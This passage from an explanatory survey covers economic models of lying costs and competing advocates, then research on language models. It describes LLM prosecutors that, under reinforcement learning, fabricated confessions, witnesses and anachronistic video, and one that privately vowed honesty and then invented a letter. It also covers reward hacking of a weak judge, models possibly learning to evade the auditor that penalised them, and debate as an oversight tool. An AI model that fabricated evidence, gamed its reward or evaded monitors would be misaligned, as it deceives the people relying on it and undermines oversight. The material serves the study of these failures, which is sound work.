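In some equilibria, the receiver nevertheless always learns t. In one of them, the opponent always tells the truth, while the supporter claims 1 whenever t is between 0 and 1. The receiver approves only if the supporter claims at least 1, a claim that would cost the supporter more than approval is worth when t is negative. But suppose t is 0.5 and the supporter avoids the cost of lying, so that both senders report 0.5. To sustain the equilibrium, the receiver must still reject, as if t were probably negative. That belief is implausible, because the opponent would never overstate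 t. If the receiver assumes instead that only the supporter has deviated, it believes the opponent and approves. The supporter then has no reason to exaggerate, so the original strategies are no longer an equilibrium.

Vaccari proves that every equilibrium in which the receiver always decides correctly fails this test. All of these equilibria also break down if there is a small chance that the receiver misreads a report. An equilibrium in which the receiver ignores both senders is also impossible, because the senders would then tell the truth to avoid the cost of lying, and the receiver would want to listen to them.

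To find a more plausible equilibrium, Vaccari adds two conditions. The first is that, when the reports conflict, a higher report from either sender always makes approval look better to the receiver. The second applies to two particular pairs of reports that only a state of 0 could explain. Only one pattern of behaviour satisfies both conditions. In the symmetric example, the receiver follows whichever report is further from 0.

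If t is 0.5, the opponent has to report less than −0.5 to win against an honest supporter. That lie costs at least 1, but rejection is worth only 0.5 to the opponent, so both tell the truth. For positive t, lying stops at t = 0.39, where its cost, (2t)², equals its value, 1 − t. The same holds at −0.39 with the roles reversed.

Between these cut-offs, both senders randomise. If the supporter always told the truth at t = 0.2, the opponent could win by reporting slightly less than −0.2. The supporter would then want to exaggerate by just enough to beat that report, and the opponent would want to report an even lower number. Vaccari's formulas give the following results for positive states, and those for negative states are the mirror image.

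| State t | Supporter tells the truth | Opponent tells the truth | Receiver wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 49% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 80% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 96% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The sender favoured by the true state lies more often. At t = 0.2, the supporter exaggerates 80 per cent of the time to protect itself against an opponent that lies 20 per cent of the time. When the opponent is honest about a positive state, both reports are positive and the receiver learns that the lower one is true. Wrong decisions happen mostly when the state is near 0, where they harm the receiver least.

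### What a rival source adds and wastes

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares this equilibrium with a market in which only the supporter reports, using the same example, with t drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the least informative equilibrium with one source, the supporter claims 0.39 for every state between −0.39 and 0.39, and the receiver approves. The receiver therefore makes the wrong decision whenever t is between −0.39 and 0. The figures below follow from the paper's equilibria.

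| | Receiver's average loss from wrong decisions | Average spent on misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter only, least informative equilibrium | 0.029 | 0.061 |
| Supporter only, receiver requires a claim of at least 1 | 0 | 0.127 |
| Supporter and opponent | 0.006 | 0.093 |

Compared with the first row, adding an opponent removes about four fifths of the receiver's loss but raises spending on misreporting by half. In Emons and Fluet's model, adding an opponent halves spending on falsification and leaves every award unchanged. The results differ because an arbiter who averages two claims gives each party less influence, and so less reason to distort. When only one side can win, each tries to outdo the other, and even the loser has spent on misreporting. At t = 0, each spends on average exactly what its even chance of winning is worth. A receiver that also counted misreporting costs would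 want the opponent only if it gave its own loss about a third more weight than those costs.

As with the raised passing mark for car emissions, the receiver in the second row never errs, but supporters with good products spend a lot. Sanesi and Vaccari prove that a sceptical enough receiver always does better with one source than with two. Their case for competition depends on setting aside equilibria with such a sceptical receiver, which they do because the receiver has to approve after a claim of 1 but reject after a claim of 0.99.

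With the least informative equilibrium as the benchmark, they find that the receiver gains from an opponent whenever the two sources are symmetric. The receiver also gains if lying is costly enough for the opponent, however biased the opponent is. The opponent then stops lying, but the threat that it will contradict the supporter remains. Decisions that are better for the receiver can still reduce total welfare, because the receiver ignores what the decision is worth to the two sources.

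Hyun Song Shin showed that when evidence is hard, meaning that it cannot be falsified, a decision-maker learns more from two opposed parties than from her own investigation. He suspected that this result depended on the evidence being hard. Vaccari confirms his suspicion for any finite lying cost, because two parties who can falsify evidence always leave some errors, while a good enough investigator leaves almost none. The proof does not show how good a real investigator would have to be.

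### Facts that can be withheld but not faked

Barring one party from reporting can improve decisions even when nobody can lie. In *Strategic communication with reporting costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2019), each party can either prove the true state at a cost or stay silent. If proof were free, one party would be enough, as in the hard-evidence benchmark. When proof is costly, neither party reports a state close to what the arbiter would decide without a report, because the gain would not cover the cost.

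Suppose the right award t lies between 0 and 1, with a density that rises linearly to a peak at 1/2 and falls symmetrically above it. Proving t costs either party 0.1. If both may report, the arbiter awards 1/2 after silence. The defendant then reports only when t is below 0.4 and the plaintiff only when t is above 0.6, so t remains undisclosed in 36 per cent of cases.

Now suppose the arbiter refuses to hear the plaintiff. If the defendant is silent, she infers that the amount is high and awards 0.8, so the defendant reports every amount below 0.7. The undisclosed range is longer, from 0.7 to 1, but it contains only 18 per cent of cases. The arbiter's average squared error falls from 0.00113 to 0.0009. If all amounts were equally likely, barring the plaintiff would make no difference.

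Barring a party is a crude substitute for commitment. If the arbiter could commit to awarding 1 after silence, the defendant would report everything below 0.9 and the arbiter's error would fall to 0.0001. Barring a party and commitment both reduce the error by putting the burden of proof on the defendant, who also bears the cost of more reports. The arbiter in this model ignores that cost, but the arbiter who chose how many parties to hear counted it.

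### Penalties and concealment

Sanesi and Vaccari's result suggests using penalties to make lying costly for both sides. But a liar can respond by making the lie harder to discover. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that theories of law enforcement have concentrated on how the state catches offenders and largely ignored how offenders avoid being caught. Penalties for perjury and obstruction of justice discourage an offender from covering up, but if she does so anyway, they encourage her to hide the cover-up better.

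For example, suppose a party that fabricates a document faces a fine F, and that spending h on concealment reduces the probability of discovery to 1/(1 + h). It chooses h to minimise

h + F/(1 + h),

which gives h = √F − 1. With a fine of 4, it spends 1 on concealment, and the authorities discover half of all fabrications. With a fine of 16, it spends 3 and they discover a quarter. Quadrupling the fine raises the total cost of fabrication only from 3 to 7. A party that gains 5 from the document gives up, while one that gains 8 still fabricates it and hides it three times as thoroughly. The calculation of a lying cost as qF, with a fixed detection probability q, therefore overstates what a higher fine achieves.

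Sanchirico considers such penalties relatively ineffective and prefers to design investigations and trials that make concealment less worthwhile. He recommends procedures that exploit people's cognitive limits and the instability of agreements between accomplices. For instance, questioning witnesses separately makes it harder for them to keep a shared false story consistent and gives each a chance to betray the others.

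The harm done by falsified evidence also depends on what trials are for. Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence Tampering*, objects to judging a trial only by how well it uncovers past events, because trials also influence how people behave long before any dispute. If that influence counts too, evidence that people can fake may still be useful. For example, a careful factory might be able to document its safety checks cheaply, while a careless one would have to pay a lot to forge the same records. A court that asks for those records then gives factories a reason to be careful, even if some are forged.

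## Language models trained to persuade, and the evidence they fabricate

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated trials in which both the prosecutor and the juror were language models. The prosecutor's training rewarded it for raising the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt, and it learned to fabricate confessions, witnesses and documents. It faced no penalty for inventing this evidence.

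### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

The 1,221 cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and date from 1674 to 1913. Each has a short description and a fixed list of evidence, such as a constable's testimony about what he found under a bed. Only the prosecutor sees the list. The prosecutor and the juror, both language models, exchange messages for three rounds, and after each round the juror rates how likely the defendant is to be guilty.

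Wei and colleagues trained two small models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, as prosecutors. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned more reward. The reward was the juror's final belief in guilt minus its initial belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. They instructed the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but the reward included no penalty for dishonesty. They trained the models on 1,121 of the cases and tested them on the other 100.

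The juror was a larger model that did not learn during the experiment. A neutral juror started with a belief of 0.5, while a stubborn one started at 0.1 and demanded specific, well-supported proof. Both were told that the prosecutor might hold evidence back, but that whatever evidence it did reveal "is always true".

Before training, the smaller model raised the stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 on average and the larger one by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86, which left the juror about 96 per cent sure of guilt. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained prosecutors also more often distorted real evidence and told the juror what to believe.

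After training, the smaller model fabricated evidence in 73 per cent of games with the neutral juror and in nearly all games with the stubborn one.

In one test case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor began with mostly real testimony and raised the stubborn juror's belief to 0.45. It then produced a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was on the list, and surveillance video did not exist at the time.

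Both models also made substantially more fabricated claims after their courtroom training than before it in two games they had not trained on. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient. The larger model's count more than doubled. A model with 14 billion parameters showed a similar pattern in the courtroom.

### How reliable the counts are

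Another copy of the juror model, this time with access to the evidence list, identified the fabrications. Under its rules, a claim counted only if it added a specific, checkable fact, such as a named person, a document or a date, that was not on the list. The rules excluded unjustified inferences and statements that something was missing. The labelling may not have been fully consistent, because these rules would exclude the paper's own example of a fabricated claim, that no one reported seeing a phantom on a certain night.

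Doctoral students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95 per cent of them, though seeing the verdicts may have influenced the students. None of the 30 games came from the models trained on belief alone, which fabricated the most. The students also checked only whether each forbidden strategy occurred, not how many claims were invented. The large increase in fabrication is therefore better supported than the exact counts.

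Wei and colleagues acknowledge that human jurors might have reacted differently. A surveillance video from before 1914 would surely have made some of them suspicious. The trained models are also much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Wei and colleagues cite a test by Andon Labs in which one leading model, Claude Opus 5, used misaligned strategies to get better prices from suppliers, but that test does not show how training for persuasion would affect such a model.

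### Deliberate lies and unnoticed ones

Wei and colleagues call a fabricated claim deception if the model knows it is not in the evidence, and hallucination if the model fails to notice. To tell the two apart, they collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the prosecutor models whether each was a true fact about the case.

The model was asked about the fabricated claim in two ways. First, it was shown the case and the evidence outside the trial. Second, the trial was replayed up to the moment before the fabrication, when the judge interrupted with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully. If a model rejects the claim when asked, it could have known that it was fabricating, but if it accepts the claim, it may have made an honest mistake.

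The models accepted some fabricated claims even outside the trial, so Wei and colleagues conclude that fabrication comes from both deception and hallucination. Models from later in training accepted more of the same false claims than earlier ones did, although the claims invented late in training were easier to recognise as false. This suggests that training made the models' fabrications more blatant while making the models worse at detecting them.

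The models also made more errors when asked in the middle of a trial. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign of more hallucination under pressure, but a prosecutor that calls its false claim true may be continuing to lie. The answers given outside the trial are better evidence of what a model can recognise, but they do not show whether it used that ability while arguing.

Theoretical models of lying assume that the sender knows the truth. A guilty conscience can restrain only a speaker who knows she is lying, and a detector that looks for nervousness can catch only such a speaker. An outside auditor can penalise a false claim whether or not the sender knows it is false. But a sender that cannot tell its false claims from its true ones cannot avoid the penalty by choosing to be honest, though it could make fewer claims.

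### Which remedies worked

Wei and colleagues first tried giving the prosecutor written guidance that defined 31 permitted strategies and 11 forbidden ones, including false information, misrepresentation and threats. Some models also learned from 614 demonstrations in which the auditor had found no forbidden strategy. These demonstrations came from either the model itself or OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

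Both measures reduced the use of forbidden strategies at first, but the models quickly returned to them when training rewarded only belief. In one game, a model wrote in its private reasoning that it would make no false claims, then showed the juror an invented letter.

The next remedy deducted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each forbidden strategy that the auditor found in a game, which is as much as the prosecutor would gain by raising the juror's belief by 0.3. The table shows percentage changes, with the smaller model first.

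| Preparation | Forbidden strategies before reinforcement learning | Forbidden strategies after 200 steps with penalties | Gain in persuasiveness after those steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance only | −6 / −14 | −57 / −55 | +27 / +26 |
| Guidance and the model's own demonstrations | −19 / −27 | similar to guidance only | similar to guidance only |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | −45 / −16 | −72 / −61 | +31 / +49 |

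The combination in the last row worked best. It brought the small models to about the same balance of persuasiveness and good conduct as GPT-5.4-mini and the more capable GPT-5.5. But they were less persuasive than when trained on belief alone with the standard instructions, which had raised persuasiveness by 76 per cent for the smaller model and 132 per cent for the larger one.

Penalties reduced coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe, more than they reduced false or distorted evidence. They also reduced forbidden strategies in the house and nutrition games. But the same auditor imposed the penalties and measured the improvement, so some of it could reflect models learning to use strategies the auditor misses. The students' review gives some reassurance, because it included games played by models halfway through training with penalties.

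Finally, Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutors to recognise fabrications. The training examples included real evidence, paraphrases of it, versions with one altered detail, and claims that the models had invented. The prosecutors learned to recognise invented claims almost perfectly, but used about as many forbidden strategies as before. Penalties reduced the use of those strategies but did not improve recognition much.

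Senders in the theoretical models always recognise their own lies and tell them whenever lying benefits them, so better recognition alone should not be expected to make a prosecutor honest. Wei and colleagues tested better recognition only with the reward that had no penalty. It might be more useful to a prosecutor that loses something by fabricating.

### The trials as a game with lying costs

Wei and colleagues base their description of persuasion loosely on Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, but they do not analyse lying costs. Their original reward can be interpreted as the payoff of a sender with no lying cost, and the penalty as similar to a fine after an audit whose result the receiver never sees. Min and Ederer's committed sender lied more when lies were flagged but not fined, whereas these prosecutors lose reward when the auditor catches them.

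With a penalty of 0.3, a prosecutor gains from fabricating evidence only if it raises the juror's final belief by more than 0.3. In the stolen-clothes case, a prosecutor trained with guidance, demonstrations and penalties brought the juror to 0.82 by the second round without inventing a confession or a video, so fabrication could then have added at most 0.18. But the penalty applies only once per game to each forbidden strategy, so a prosecutor that has already fabricated one claim can fabricate more without further penalty. Penalizing each invented claim separately would remove this incentive.

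The juror in the experiment, however, treats everything it is told as hard evidence, because its instructions say that the evidence is true. In equilibrium, a juror would know that this prosecutor produces a confession whether or not one exists, and would ignore confessions. The experiment's juror is closer to the credulous receivers in Kartik and colleagues' model, although its responses give the prosecutor, which always benefits from a higher belief, no reason to hold back.

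This may also explain why a sceptical juror led to more fabrication. When Kamenica and Gentzkow's receiver is more sceptical, the sender has to lie less to remain believable. This juror doubts that the defendant is guilty but has been told not to doubt the evidence, so its scepticism only increases how much evidence the prosecutor needs. The prosecutor also has more to gain, since it can raise this juror's belief by up to 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the neutral juror.

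The prosecutor's information is also different, because it includes the contents of the evidence but not whether the defendant is guilty. The experiment measures how far the juror's belief moves, not whether the verdict is right, so it cannot show how much fabrication reduces the juror's accuracy.

### Persuading people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, in which 19 language models tried to change people's minds on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

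Telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most effective of eight prompting strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Conversations with more checkable claims were generally more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but accuracy was lower where persuasion was stronger. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. Smaller open models became more persuasive and slightly less accurate when another model selected the reply it predicted would be most persuasive.

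Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training had an effect of 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 on average. With this combination, the model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or six to seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation had between five and six checkable claims, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate.

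The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information led it to make more inaccurate claims but did not make it more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The inaccuracies look more like a by-product of making many claims.

In the Old Bailey games, false information was among the strategies most strongly associated with a rise in the juror's belief, even after adjusting for case difficulty. This is a correlation, and honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with a rise. Fabrication could be more useful in court than in political discussion, because a prosecutor that has used up its list of evidence can offer new facts only by inventing them, while a model discussing politics can draw on any fact it knows.

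### Debates with checked quotations

In the earlier *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about the answer to a question on a short story that the judge could not read. A program compared the debaters' quotations with the story and marked exact matches as verified, so debaters could not pass off invented quotations as verified ones. The verified quotations were therefore hard evidence, while the arguments around them, which nobody checked, were closer to cheap talk.

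The judge chose between two answers. In a debate, two models argued, one for each answer. In the comparison, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

| | Correct answers, human judges | Correct answers, model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the advocates more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This made the model judge less accurate when it heard a single adviser, but more accurate when it heard two debaters, because the debater with the right answer benefited more. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) similarly found that models argued most persuasively for what they believed, though they sometimes produced more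 elaborate arguments for the opposite side.

The quotations were important to this result. Model judges did worse when debaters could use only arguments, and did better with quotations alone than with both. Some judges also gave weight to unverified quotations, despite instructions to trust only verified ones. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings with verifiable evidence, because without it a debater could make up a story to support the wrong answer. The Old Bailey prosecutors made up stories in much the same way, with no program to check their exhibits and no defence lawyer to challenge them.

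Debate had less consistent benefits in later studies where neither side had a source text hidden from the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a misconception about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Judges were still wrong 42 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

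Weaker language models mostly gained little from debate when acting as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

Those debaters had no special training for debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. As training continued, the judge approved more answers, but fewer of them were right. The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic, which argued against each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent.

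The critic could mislead the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain real mistakes.
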